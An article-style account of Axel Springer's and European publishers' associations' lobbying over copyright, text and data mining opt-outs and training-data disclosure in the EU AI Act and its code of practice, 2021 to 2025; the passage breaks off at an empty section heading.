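# Axel Springer's lobbying on copyright and generative AI in the EU AI Act

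## The company, its associations and the copyright rules before 2023

Axel Springer is a German publishing group based in Berlin that owns the tabloid *Bild*, the daily *Welt* and the news outlets Politico and Business Insider. mediadb.eu's *The 10 Largest German Media and Knowledge Groups 2023* (2024) ranks it third among German media groups, with sales of about €4 billion in 2023. While the EU negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) in 2023 and 2024, publishers' associations lobbied over how it would treat copyright. The dispute was over whether AI companies may copy newspaper articles to build their models, on what terms, and how much they must disclose about the copying.

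In September 2024 Axel Springer announced a split in which the investors KKR and CPP Investments would take majority control of its classified advertising business, while Friede Springer and the chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, would keep the news brands and the price-comparison site Idealo. The split makes the remaining company more dependent on journalism, and therefore more affected by what others are allowed to do with its articles for free.

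### The company's lobbyists and its associations

Companies that lobby the German parliament or government enter their details in a public register. Axel Springer's July 2026 entry, Deutscher Bundestag's *Axel Springer SE* (2026), lists lobbying costs of €300,001 to €310,000 for 2025 and a lobbying staff of 4.99 full-time equivalents. The June 2025 version, Deutscher Bundestag's *Axel Springer SE* (2025), lists €390,001 to €400,000 and 5.05 full-time equivalents for 2024, so spending fell by nearly a quarter while the team stayed about the same size. One of the six lobbyists on the 2025 list had sat in the Bundestag until March of that year. These sums are for lobbying in Berlin, so they are a poor guide to what the company spent in Brussels, where the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act.

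The 2026 entry also lists 26 memberships, some of them far from publishing (there is one for hotels and restaurants). Five matter most for press copyright in Germany and the EU:

- The Bundesverband Digitalpublisher und Zeitungsverleger (BDZV) represents German newspaper and digital publishers, with 318 media brands according to BDZV's *Rechenschaftsbericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*, its annual report.
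- The Medienverband der freien Presse (MVFP) represents German magazine publishers.
- The European Publishers Council (EPC) is a club of chairmen and chief executives from Europe's leading media groups.
- The European Magazine Media Association (EMMA) represents magazine publishers at European level.
- The European Newspaper Publishers' Association (ENPA) does the same for newspapers, and often issues statements jointly with EMMA.

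All five associations already appear in the June 2025 version of the register. Membership in 2023 has to be inferred from earlier and later evidence. Döpfner was president of the BDZV until November 2022. A Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2022) in February 2022 lists Axel Springer as an EPC member, and European Publishers Council's *Our members*, a list from about 2010, includes Döpfner. Axel Springer was therefore almost certainly a member of the BDZV and the EPC in 2023. It was probably also a member of the MVFP, EMMA and ENPA, but the dated evidence for those three starts only in 2025.

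Axel Springer was a member of the BDZV but did not control it, so the association's demands from 2023 represent a large and sometimes quarrelsome membership rather than Axel Springer alone. When Döpfner announced that he would step down as BDZV president, BDZV (2022) gave two reasons. Axel Springer's purchase of Politico required more of his time in America, and small and regional publishers needed a leader who did not represent a large international company. His presidency ended in November 2022, when the association replaced its presidium with a board under three chairs (BDZV, 2022). In May 2023, BDZV's press release *Für glaubwürdigen und herausragenden Journalismus* (2023) introduced the board members, all from other publishers, with one seat still open. It also mentioned AI applications as a new question for the association.

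The EPC is closer to a lobby of the big groups. LobbyFacts' *European Publishers Council (EPC)* lists lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999 for 2019, though LobbyFacts warns that the EPC may have over-declared them. It also lists 42 meetings with the European Commission by September 2021.

### What an AI developer may copy

A computer has to copy a text before it can analyse it. A program called a crawler fetches web pages, the pages are stored in a dataset, a developer downloads the dataset, and the training run processes it. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, lists copies at each of these stages and treats them as acts of reproduction wherever copyright protects the text. EU law has counted even a fleeting technical copy as a reproduction since a 1991 directive on computer programs. Several copyright scholars still contest that choice, according to the European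 Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025). A developer who copies an article therefore needs either the rightsholder's permission or an exception in the law.

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive created two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research, even if the publisher objects. Article 4, the exception that matters to AI companies, allows anyone, including commercial firms, to mine works if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not objected. It does not require them to pay the rightsholder.

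Article 4 also limits publishers' rights more than its technical name suggests. Article 15 of the same directive gives press publishers their own right over online use of their publications by internet services, known as the press publishers' right. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) includes this right among those that Article 4 limits, so the same directive created both the right and a large exception to it. However, Article 4 covers only copying and extraction, so it gives no permission to publish the resulting dataset or to show readers a protected article in a chatbot's answer.

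Article 4(3) lets a rightsholder opt out of the text and data mining exception. The opt-out must be express and take an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable signal for online content. A publisher can put it in a page's metadata or use a tool that addresses crawlers directly. Quintais mentions two such tools, Google-Extended and a crawler blocker from Cloudflare. Once the opt-out is valid, a commercial developer needs the publisher's permission, and the publisher can charge for it.

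The scope of an opt-out is much less clear. Under the directive's explanatory recitals, a publisher can opt out in a website's terms and conditions. In September 2024 a Hamburg court remarked in passing that ordinary prose in such terms would be enough, but Quintais argues that the terms must also be machine-readable. It is also unclear whether an opt-out covers an article or only a particular digital copy. If it covers only the copy, and a publisher blocks crawlers on its own site but a licensed partner does not, a developer may mine the partner's version. The European Copyright Society notes that it is unsettled whether an opt-out made after the mining has any effect. This is a problem for publishers who learned what crawlers were collecting only when chatbots became famous.

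In the Hamburg case, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of image links and descriptions, some of which commercial AI companies later use. The court classed LAION as a research organisation, so its copying fell under Article 3, where opt-outs have no effect. The European Copyright Society wants lawmakers to clarify how Articles 3 and 4 fit together, so that commercial developers cannot avoid opt-outs by using research datasets.

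Even a publisher that has opted out correctly cannot check how its articles are used afterwards. Its server logs may record a crawler's visit, but the storing, filtering and training take place on other companies' machines. Often the crawler belongs to a third party such as Common Crawl, which collects web pages for others to use, in which case the model's developer never visits the publisher's site. A finished model consists of numerical weights and contains no list of sources. Sometimes a model reproduces a passage it has memorised, which is a clue that the passage was in the training data, but the absence of such a passage does not show that the publisher's articles were left out. To enforce the opt-out, a publisher first has to show that its articles were in the training data, and the developer holds that information. Disclosure is therefore very valuable to publishers, even though a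 disclosure rule brings them no revenue by itself.

### Whether the exception covers generative AI

All of this assumes that training a generative model counts as text and data mining. If it does, developers can copy a publisher's work without paying unless the publisher objects. Otherwise, commercial developers have needed a licence from the start, whether or not the publisher objected, unless another exception applies.

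The argument that the exceptions cover generative AI training starts from the directive's definition of text and data mining, which includes any automated technique that generates information and gives patterns, trends and correlations only as examples. Training extracts statistical patterns from text, so it fits the definition fairly easily. Quintais calls the point mostly settled and finds the opposite view hard to square with EU law. The European Copyright Society also holds that the exceptions apply to the development of generative models. Both rely partly on recital 105 of the 2024 AI Act, which presents text and data mining as a technique for developing such models and refers developers to the 2019 opt-out. The recital is good evidence of what lawmakers assumed in 2024, but at the start of 2023 the argument rested on the directive alone.

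Opponents of applying the text and data mining exception to generative AI argue that it was written for a different purpose. The directive dates from 2019, before generative AI was a commercial product, and its drafters had analysis in mind, whereas a generative model produces new text that can stand in for the works it was trained on. The legal scholar Tim Dornis argues along these lines that generative training is not text and data mining. Complete Music Update reported that a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee concluded that lawmakers had not designed the exception "to accommodate the expressive and synthetic nature of generative AI training". PACE also notes doubts about whether the exception applies. *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), from Open Future, a think tank that favours open access to knowledge, responds that critics underestimate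 the existing framework, which it says coped with generative AI much as it should.

The purpose argument seems stronger as a complaint about the policy than as a reading of the definition. A broadly worded rule rarely excludes a technology just because lawmakers did not foresee it. But a middle position is more damaging to developers than it first appears. The scholar Eleonora Rosati argues that some copying around training, such as later searches and retrieval from a dataset, may fall outside the exception even if the core of training falls inside it. The European Copyright Society likewise supports applying the exception to only parts of the process, and excludes everything after training, including the generation of answers.

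A separate argument concerns the three-step test, which allows a copyright exception only in special cases, and only if it does not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Publishers would like to cite the readers they lose to chatbots. The European Copyright Society rejects this on legal grounds, because the loss comes from the model's output and Article 4 covers only copying for training. It accepts that lost income from licensing datasets might count. On that reasoning, publishers strengthen their case against unlicensed copying by selling more training licences.

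The question was still unresolved in 2026, when an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice gave an opinion on the exception. It also put publishers in an odd tactical position, because anyone who demands that AI companies respect opt-outs concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that the exception applies.

### Earlier fights over payment

Axel Springer had been fighting technology companies over copyright for years before ChatGPT. Meyer (2024), who once worked for the company at Politico, describes in *Politico’s publisher attacks Google yet again* a long history of battles with Google over payment for the text snippets and thumbnail images in search results. The press publishers' right of 2019 gave publishers a legal basis for such claims across the EU. Publishers disagreed about who would gain from it. In his 2022 resignation letter, Döpfner insisted that the right mainly protects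 smaller houses and complained that others thought it served the large ones.

A right to payment is of limited use to publishers if a platform can refuse to deal with them. Australia passed a law in February 2021 that required Google and Facebook to pay publishers for linking to their content, with compulsory arbitration if they refused. European publishers saw a chance to get similar rules through the Digital Markets Act, an EU law then under negotiation that regulates the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers".

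The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *MEPs pooh-pooh publisher’s call for Australia-style arbitration rights* that an Axel Springer lobbyist had a video call in early 2021 with Anthony Whelan, digital adviser to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. According to the minutes, the company praised the draft's "positive start" but wanted the EU to consider negotiation rights for the press publishers' right as well. The article dates the call to late January, but Fanta's (2021) request for the minutes, *Meeting with Axel Springer SE on 08/02/2021*, gives 8 February, citing the EU's Transparency Register. The Commission at first released the minutes with a passage blacked out to protect commercial interests.

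The associations then took up the cause in public. The EPC proposed arbitration that February, and on 22 February Microsoft (2021) announced a joint call with Europe's press publishers for a mechanism on the Australian model. ENPA reported that it and EMMA were also looking into the Australian model and wanted platforms banned from demanding a free licence as a condition of access. The order of events suggests, but does not show, that the associations acted on Axel Springer's behalf. They had their own reasons to act, and the Australian law was widely reported.

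Members of the European Parliament leading work on the legislation were unenthusiastic about the proposal. Andrus Ansip, who had helped pass the 2019 directive as a Commission vice-president, did not want to reopen it and feared a "never-ending story" if Parliament kept adding issues. Andreas Schwab, Parliament's chief negotiator, found the proposal too vague to discuss and preferred to adopt the legislation quickly. Evelyne Gebhardt pointed out that the directive already contained an arbitration mechanism, and proposed widening a fairness rule in the draft instead. Marcel Kolaja, for the Greens, thought Australian-style arbitration was an inappropriate intervention in the market. Martin Schirdewan of the Left objected that the 2019 rules already favoured incumbents such as Axel Springer over smaller publishers. Alex Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, was more favourable and had welcomed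 the Australian approach.

The News Media Alliance, an American association to which Axel Springer also belongs, cited reports that negotiators had added fair access terms for news publishers and an arbitration mechanism to the Digital Markets Act at the last minute in 2022. Whether the terms required payment was immediately disputed. Felix Reda, a former MEP and a critic of the press publishers' right, argued that fair access implies no duty to pay. The French minister Cédric O told reporters that payment was of course included, but MEPs contradicted him. When Parliament adopted the law, EMMA's *European press publishers welcome the adoption of the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* praised fair and non-discriminatory access to search engines, social media and app stores. Fanta (2025), in *Meetings with Axel Springer*, lists the company's meetings with Commissioner Thierry Breton in March 2021,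 January 2022 and June 2022, but does not give their subjects.

The AI Act was another law on a different subject to which publishers could try to add a copyright rule. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and modelled it on product safety law, which public authorities enforce, whereas copyright gives private owners claims they can take to court. The proposal contained nothing on copyright, and the duties that the final Act places on providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini) were added only late in the negotiations. At the start of 2023, publishers who wanted such duties had to persuade Parliament or the member states to write them in.

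## The AI Act negotiations, 2023 to 2024

Publishers got their first result in Parliament. The member states had settled their position in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, but Parliament was still writing its amendments in spring 2023. By 16 May the draft contained a copyright clause, which the law firm Freshfields quoted, and on 14 June Parliament adopted the clause with the rest of its negotiating position. The European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives the count as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

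### Parliament's clause of June 2023

The clause, Article 28b(4)(c), applied to "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament's text would have required any company that supplied such a model for generative AI, or turned one into a generative product, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Open-source models were not exempt.

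Publishers would have learned something about the use of their articles that they could not otherwise find out, but they would have gained little else. The clause expressly left copyright law unchanged and did not mention the opt-out, so a developer could have ignored every opt-out on the web and still complied with the clause by publishing a sufficiently detailed summary. Parliament did not define "sufficiently detailed".

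The clause's restriction to protected works was probably its weakest point. Copyright arises automatically, so developers have no complete register for sorting billions of web pages into protected and unprotected ones. Quintais called the duty "impossible to comply with" as worded.

A coalition of rightsholders that included news media publishers called Parliament's proposal "a step in the right direction" in GESAC's open letter *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*.

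### What rightsholders wanted on top

The EPC's public demands that summer went much further than a summary. On 9 August 2023 it joined nine other organisations, including the news agencies AP and AFP, in the open letter *Preserving public trust in media through unified AI regulation and practices* (2023). Cross-Kovoor (2023), in *Global Publishing Groups Call for Legal Framework for AI Applications in News*, lists five demands:

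- transparency about the makeup of all training sets
- rightsholders' consent to the use of their work in training data and in outputs
- collective negotiation between media companies and AI developers
- clear labelling of AI-generated content
- steps by developers against bias and misinformation

Parliament's copyright clause partly met the first of these demands and none of the others. The demand for consent is the most ambitious, because the text-and-data-mining exception treats publishers who do not object as having given permission, and a consent rule would reverse that. Collective negotiation matters because competition law limits how far rival publishers can bargain together.

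The letter is weaker evidence about the AI Act than it might seem. AP's *Journalists seek regulations to govern fast-moving artificial intelligence technology* describes it as setting out priorities for rules on AI in general, and the signatories were mostly American or international bodies. CEPIC's *Leading media organizations call for global AI policy to protect editorial integrity* lists ten signatories. Axel Springer is not among them, but it belongs to two associations that are listed, the EPC and the News Media Alliance.

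On 19 September 2023, Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' associations, published the most detailed proposal for changing the Act, a redraft of Parliament's clause. Its *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act* (2023) replaced the summary of training content with a complete and current list, detailed enough to identify each item, for example by its exact web address. Developers would also need express permission before training and would have to pay rightsholders, who could not waive the payment. The alliance shared publishers' interest in disclosure, but it cited layoffs at Axel Springer's own newsrooms as evidence that generative AI replaces authors.

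German rightsholders then took the demand for identification to the federal government. In SPIO's *Stellungnahme zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023), a letter of 24 October to the economics ministry, they asked Germany to support the clause and tighten it to allow "exact identification" of all protected training content. The signatories included the music society GEMA, the German football league and Corint Media, a collecting society that manages rights for *Welt*'s website among others. BDZV did not sign. Corint Media's signature is the letter's closest link to Axel Springer, but the link is weak because a publisher that lets a society manage its rights does not necessarily approve everything the society asks for.

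BDZV and MVFP later recalled that after ChatGPT's launch they had also called for comprehensive transparency about whether and how much AI systems used their content.

### The case against a copyright clause

Some publishers wanted no copyright rules in the Act. The European Independent Media Publishers association (EIMP), which represents small, independent and mostly online outlets, made this case in *AI and copyright* (2023), on the same day in September as the authors' redraft. It argued that the Act was product-safety law and therefore the wrong instrument for a subject as intricate as copyright. It wanted an impact assessment and a public consultation first, and complained that copyright provisions were "suddenly" appearing when neither the Commission's proposal nor the positions of the Council and Parliament had contained any.

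The complaint is wrong about Parliament, which had adopted the summary clause three months earlier in Amendment 399. A duty to summarise copyrighted training data is surely among the "provisions relating to copyright" that EIMP wrote of, though EIMP may have meant only rules that change copyright law, which Parliament's clause carefully avoided doing. EIMP was right about the Commission's proposal and probably about the Council's position, which predates most of the debate on generative AI.

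EIMP's wider argument still holds despite the mistake. Parliament had attached a copyright duty to a two-year-old proposal that the Commission had designed for other purposes. But EIMP's alternative, a full copyright review, would have taken years, and developers would have gone on training models without any disclosure duty in the meantime.

COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and wider access to works, supported disclosure but wanted to keep the text-and-data-mining exception. In its *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), published before the October trilogue, it joined Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe in calling the 2019 exceptions a suitable framework for AI training. The groups wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, and no obligation to list every item in a dataset. Creative Commons had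 already accepted in June, in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023), that a summary could help rightsholders who wanted to opt out.

In November COMMUNIA proposed, more specifically, that developers publish a list of the websites and other sources they had copied from and a list of the opt-out signals they had obeyed. It argued that an item-by-item list would add nothing for checking whether a developer had respected opt-outs. This is mostly right where a publisher opts out for a whole site, because the site's presence on the list is enough to raise the question of whether the opt-out was respected. The argument is less convincing for articles that reached the dataset through a licensed partner's site or someone else's copy, because a list of websites would not identify them as the publisher's. A publisher that sues also usually has to say which works the defendant copied.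 Still, a list of websites would have given publishers considerably more information than the text negotiators eventually agreed on.

### The autumn trilogues

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law in closed negotiations called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and drafted its compromise proposals. COMMUNIA reported that Spain wanted developers to show they had taken adequate measures to comply with opt-outs, and to publish their copyright policies. Spain also extended the summary from copyrighted material to all training content, so developers would not have to separate copyrighted material from the rest.

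A Spanish draft of 5 November listed "proof of compliance with copyright law" among developers' duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). This may have been the most favourable version for publishers at any stage. It would have moved at least some of the burden of proof from publishers to developers, though perhaps only before a regulator.

Five days later the talks broke down. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) attributes this to larger member states that wanted to withdraw the planned approach to foundation models. The main dispute was over whether to regulate these models at all. Copyright was a side issue, but the copyright duties were part of the same package and could have been dropped with it.

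Germany was resisting along with France and Italy, so the German rightsholders now had to lobby against their own government. On 21 November they reissued their October letter as SPIO's *Positionierung zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023). The new version added a demand that developers document their use of protected content, and it rejected the three governments' reported plan for self-regulation through codes of conduct. As evidence that such codes would fail, the group cited Ed Newton-Rex, who had just resigned as a vice-president of Stability AI. Mangin reports in *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* that two days later some fifteen European organisations of journalists, translators and other authors demanded that companies using AI prove it was trained lawfully.

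Negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The next trilogue was due on 6 December.

### The December 2023 agreement

Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after 38 hours of talks. The official text was not yet public when Keller wrote *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise*, so he worked from a draft that Politico, an Axel Springer title, had published two days before the deal. He understood the draft to match what the negotiators had agreed, apart from small technical corrections.

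The draft contained two copyright duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The first was to have "a policy to respect Union copyright law", in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. This was a gain for publishers over Parliament's text, because a developer that ignored opt-outs could now come into conflict with a regulator as well as the publisher. But it was weaker than the Spanish drafts. Developers needed a policy but no longer had to prove compliance, and the clause did not require them to publish the policy.

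But this duty also made it harder to argue that AI training had always required a licence. By telling developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, lawmakers treated training as something the text-and-data-mining exception covers. Keller thought this should end the argument over whether the exception applies, but the question was still open in 2026.

The second duty was to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the Commission's new unit for overseeing these models. The summary had to cover all training content, as Spain had proposed. But under a recital, it was to be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A developer could list its main datasets and describe the rest in narrative form.

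The recital was the deal's biggest disappointment for publishers. If a developer discloses that it trained on web pages from Common Crawl, a publisher can look up its own pages in Common Crawl's index, but it cannot tell which of them the developer kept after filtering. It would learn even less from a narrative sentence about "other publicly available websites". Keller thought that high-level descriptions would be enough for outsiders to judge whether a developer had used lawfully accessible sources. Such descriptions might expose a dataset of pirated books, but they seem unlikely to help a newspaper whose articles were lawfully on the open web with an opt-out.

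Another recital, far more favourable to rightsholders, applied the copyright-policy duty to every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Otherwise, a developer could train a model in a country with looser rules and then sell it in Europe. But copyright is territorial, and although a recital can guide how courts read an article, it cannot create a duty by itself. COMMUNIA doubted that, without an international agreement, the EU could apply its copyright law to copying done abroad, and Keller also wondered whether the requirement was legally feasible. EIMP's warning about putting copyright into product-safety law seems most convincing here.

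### Disappointment, then support

On 11 December, the European press publishers' associations EMMA and ENPA called the result disappointing in *Agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). They said that only clarity about "all sources used by the systems" would have shown whether and how developers used media content, and they wanted a general documentation requirement without further delay. EMMA's president, Mike Koedinger, argued that thorough disclosure would not impose disproportionate costs, because good technical solutions already existed. However, the cost depends on what counts as a source. Developers can list websites fairly cheaply, but listing every article takes much more work, and the associations did not say which they meant.

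BDZV and MVFP also said the agreement fell well short of expectations, in BDZV's *Einigung zum KI-Gesetz der EU* (2023), and called on lawmakers to close the gaps. They said they assumed the EU did not want to expropriate media and creative workers. The text had not been officially published, and they qualified their criticism of its transparency rules with "by all appearances".

Other supporters of disclosure liked the deal better. GEMA, which had signed both German letters, called it a step in the right direction that needed sharpening. COMMUNIA thought it struck a good balance and was pleased that the summary covered all training data.

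The member states' ambassadors were to vote on the text on 2 February 2024, and Germany's support was uncertain after the autumn. On 26 January a broad alliance of German cultural and media associations, including BDZV and MVFP, signed an open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four other members of the government. In the letter, Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), they asked Germany to approve the draft without further restrictions at the expense of artists and media workers. They described the compromise as the "absolute minimum" of protection and argued that fair payment requires transparency, but they requested no changes to the text.

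The European Publishers Council (EPC) took the same position at European level. On 1 February, it joined over 200 organisations in urging member states to approve the Act the next day, in the *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders on the AI Act* (2024). The EPC called the duties "a minimum basis" for ensuring that developers respect rights and seek authorisation, and hoped they would encourage licensing. The member states' ambassadors approved the text.

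Timing explains much of the difference in tone between the pragmatic EPC and the disappointed EMMA and ENPA. In December an association could still hope to improve the text by complaining, but by February the alternative to a weak disclosure duty was possibly no duty at all. BDZV and MVFP took both positions within seven weeks, and after Parliament's vote in March, EMMA and ENPA joined the EPC in welcoming the Act as a first step.

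Axel Springer appears to have made no public statement on the Act's copyright clauses during the negotiations. Its best-known move of the period was a licence deal with OpenAI in the same month as the December agreement. The nearest statements in its own name came later and concerned copyright more generally. Döpfner spoke about AI and the news business at a London congress in April 2024, according to *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal* (2024), and in June the company registered a lobbying project on German copyright law. The company may well have lobbied privately or through its associations, but the public evidence does not show which of those associations' demands it shared.

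### The final wording

Parliament adopted the negotiated text on 13 March 2024, replacing its amendments of June 2023. The summary duty, now Article 53(1)(d), kept its December wording. The policy duty, Article 53(1)(c), changed slightly. Developers needed a policy to "respect Union copyright law" in an interim version, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52c*, and to "comply with Union law on copyright and related rights" in the final text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

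"Comply with" is a little firmer than "respect", and the mention of related rights helps newspapers because the press publishers' right is a related right rather than a copyright. The leaked December draft had also required state-of-the-art technology for spotting opt-outs only "where applicable", and those words were later removed. These changes don't look like a lobbying victory, since the associations did not ask for them in their winter statements and lawyers could easily have made them while tidying the text.

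Four recitals explain the two duties:

- Recital 105 confirms that a developer needs authorisation to mine works whose owners have validly opted out, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024).
- Recital 106 keeps the rule that the policy duty applies wherever training took place.
- Recital 107 says that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but it also protects trade secrets and keeps the preference for breadth over technical detail.
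- Recital 108 has the AI Office check that developers meet both duties, without examining the training data work by work.

Under Recital 108, the AI Office can act against a developer that has no copyright policy or training-data summary, but it will not establish whether a particular *Welt* article was in the training data, so publishers have much the same problem as before. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation that includes information about their training data. They give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, under confidentiality rules, and publishers have no right to see it. Open-source developers are mostly exempt from the documentation duty, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

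The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the two copyright duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). The Commission's consolidated version of July 2026 shows no amendment to either duty. How much a publisher can learn from a summary depends largely on the template, which the AI Office had not yet written when the Act entered into force.

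## The code of practice and the training-data summary, 2024 to 2026

The summary template and a voluntary code of practice were to settle the detail of the Act's two copyright duties. The code would show what an acceptable copyright policy looks like. Publishers who were disappointed with the Act could still hope to strengthen these duties at this stage, but not to secure a general duty to ask permission or pay, because neither document could change copyright law.

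### Who took part

Independent experts drafted the code of practice with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). One of four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The AI Office wrote the template for the training-data summary itself. Its consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 drew over 430 responses, and the office later took written comments from 111 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

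On 26 July 2024, four days before the consultation opened, dozens of German associations wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen under the name Die Kultur-, Kreativ- und Medienbranche Deutschlands (2024). They complained that their sector was missing from the AI Office's list of stakeholders and asked to take part in working out the Act's details. They also wanted developers to get prior consent and pay market rates, and at the very least wanted a workable, legally certain opt-out. BDZV, MVFP and Corint Media signed the letter, but Axel Springer did not.

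The complaint about exclusion soon became much weaker, because rightsholders' organisations commented on both documents. By 2025 they were complaining that the drafters had ignored them.

No public record appears to show Axel Springer taking part in either process under its own name. The Commission lists the 111 stakeholders only by type, so the company may have commented without being named. The public statements came from associations such as the EPC and from wider coalitions.

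### The third draft

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, was a setback for rightsholders. COMMUNIA reports that earlier drafts had committed developers to telling the public about their copyright policy and how they comply with opt-outs. The third draft only encouraged them to publish a summary of the policy.

On 28 March a coalition of rightsholders responded that "no code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft", according to Meyer (2025), in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*. Besides the lost transparency, they objected that the only opt-out the draft treated as binding was robots.txt, a file listing which pages of a website crawlers should leave alone. The Commission replied that the code was a compromise. Meyer names film producers, book publishers, record companies and journalists among the signatories, but no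 newspaper publishers' association.

Preferring no code was less risky than it sounds, because the Act's two duties would still have applied without one, and developers would have had to show compliance in some other way.

In June Angela Mills Wade of the EPC warned that weak rules and vague transparency requirements could hold back a licensing market between publishers and AI developers (Preiss, 2025, *Publishers warn EU AI rules may hurt licensing market*). She presumably meant that developers have little reason to buy articles they can take unnoticed. Jakob Kucharczyk of OpenAI answered that his company had a growing number of partnerships with news publishers. Axel Springer was one of them, and it had signed its deal before any disclosure duty applied. So the warning seems less convincing for large publishers than for small ones, which have less to offer a developer and less money for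 lawyers.

### The final code, measure by measure

The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of getting both AI developers and the creative industries comfortable with the copyright rules. The copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), has five measures.

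Measure 1.1 commits signatories to set out their copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the company. The code doesn't require them to publish the policy and still only encourages them to publish a summary, so rightsholders lost this point.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories promise that their crawlers will not get around paywalls and will exclude websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. The third draft had asked only for "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites. The paywall promise is useful to any newspaper that sells subscriptions.

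Measure 1.3, on opt-outs, requires signatories to obey robots.txt. They must also obey other machine-readable signals, such as metadata attached to an article, if a standards body has adopted them or if they are widely used and have general agreement at EU level. COMMUNIA says that it and the rightsholders both pushed for this, while a chair wanted to require only "best efforts" for anything except robots.txt. It is probably the rightsholders' biggest gain in the code, though it depends on standards that the industries still have to agree on.

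Measure 1.3 also commits signatories to make public which crawlers they use and how those crawlers handle opt-outs, so COMMUNIA's conclusion that the final code dropped all commitments to public disclosure is a little too harsh. The code encourages but does not require companies that run search engines, such as Google, to make sure that opting out of AI training doesn't hurt a site's place in search results. A newspaper that depends partly on search traffic may therefore hesitate to opt out.

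Both measures apply only to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. The drafters had planned to make developers check third-party datasets, but dropped the idea after criticism from all sides. These measures therefore don't commit a developer that downloads a dataset from Common Crawl to anything about how Common Crawl collected the articles. Copyright law still applies to the copying, but the publisher has to prove its case in court.

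Measure 1.4 commits signatories to adopt technical safeguards against their models unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and to include a ban on infringing uses in their terms. The drafters first targeted any output too similar to a protected work, then memorised passages, before settling on this wording. Because the measure covers only training content, it would probably not help a newspaper whose article a chatbot fetches from the web to answer a question.

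Under Measure 1.5, signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints, including from collecting societies such as Corint Media. Complaints must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", a standard that is hard to meet for a publisher that cannot see the training data.

### The template, field by field

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries began to apply. Developers can decline to sign the code, but they have to use the template.

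| Part of the template | What the developer discloses | What a newspaper publisher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Developer, model, EU release date, languages, types of content, latest collection date, and amount of data in one of three very broad ranges | Perhaps whether the data includes press articles |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each dataset above 3% of the public data of its kind (text, images and so on), and a general description of the rest | Which large datasets to search for its own pages |
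| Licensed data | Whether the developer has bought licences, and for which kinds of data | Whether the developer pays anyone, but not whom or how much |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description | Very little |
| Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, collection period, types of website, and a list of the main domains | Whether its website was a main source |
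| User data, synthetic data and other sources | Whether the developer used them, with short descriptions | Almost nothing about its articles |
| Opt-outs | Whether the developer signed the code, and which opt-out signals it obeyed | Whether the developer recognises the publisher's type of opt-out |
| Illegal content | General measures to avoid or remove it | Perhaps whether the developer filters out pirated copies |

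The main domains are the top 10% of all domains the developer scraped, ranked by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. It was initially unclear whether the 10% applied to each kind of data separately or to all data together, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. This could matter to newspapers, because a combined ranking by file size would favour video sites over sites that mostly carry text.

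The template also leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches current documents, such as news articles, and uses them to write its answer. The Commission excluded it because Article 53 mentions only training. It concedes that such documents may strongly influence the answers and lets developers disclose them voluntarily. This may be the template's largest gap for publishers of daily news.

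### The July 2025 rejection

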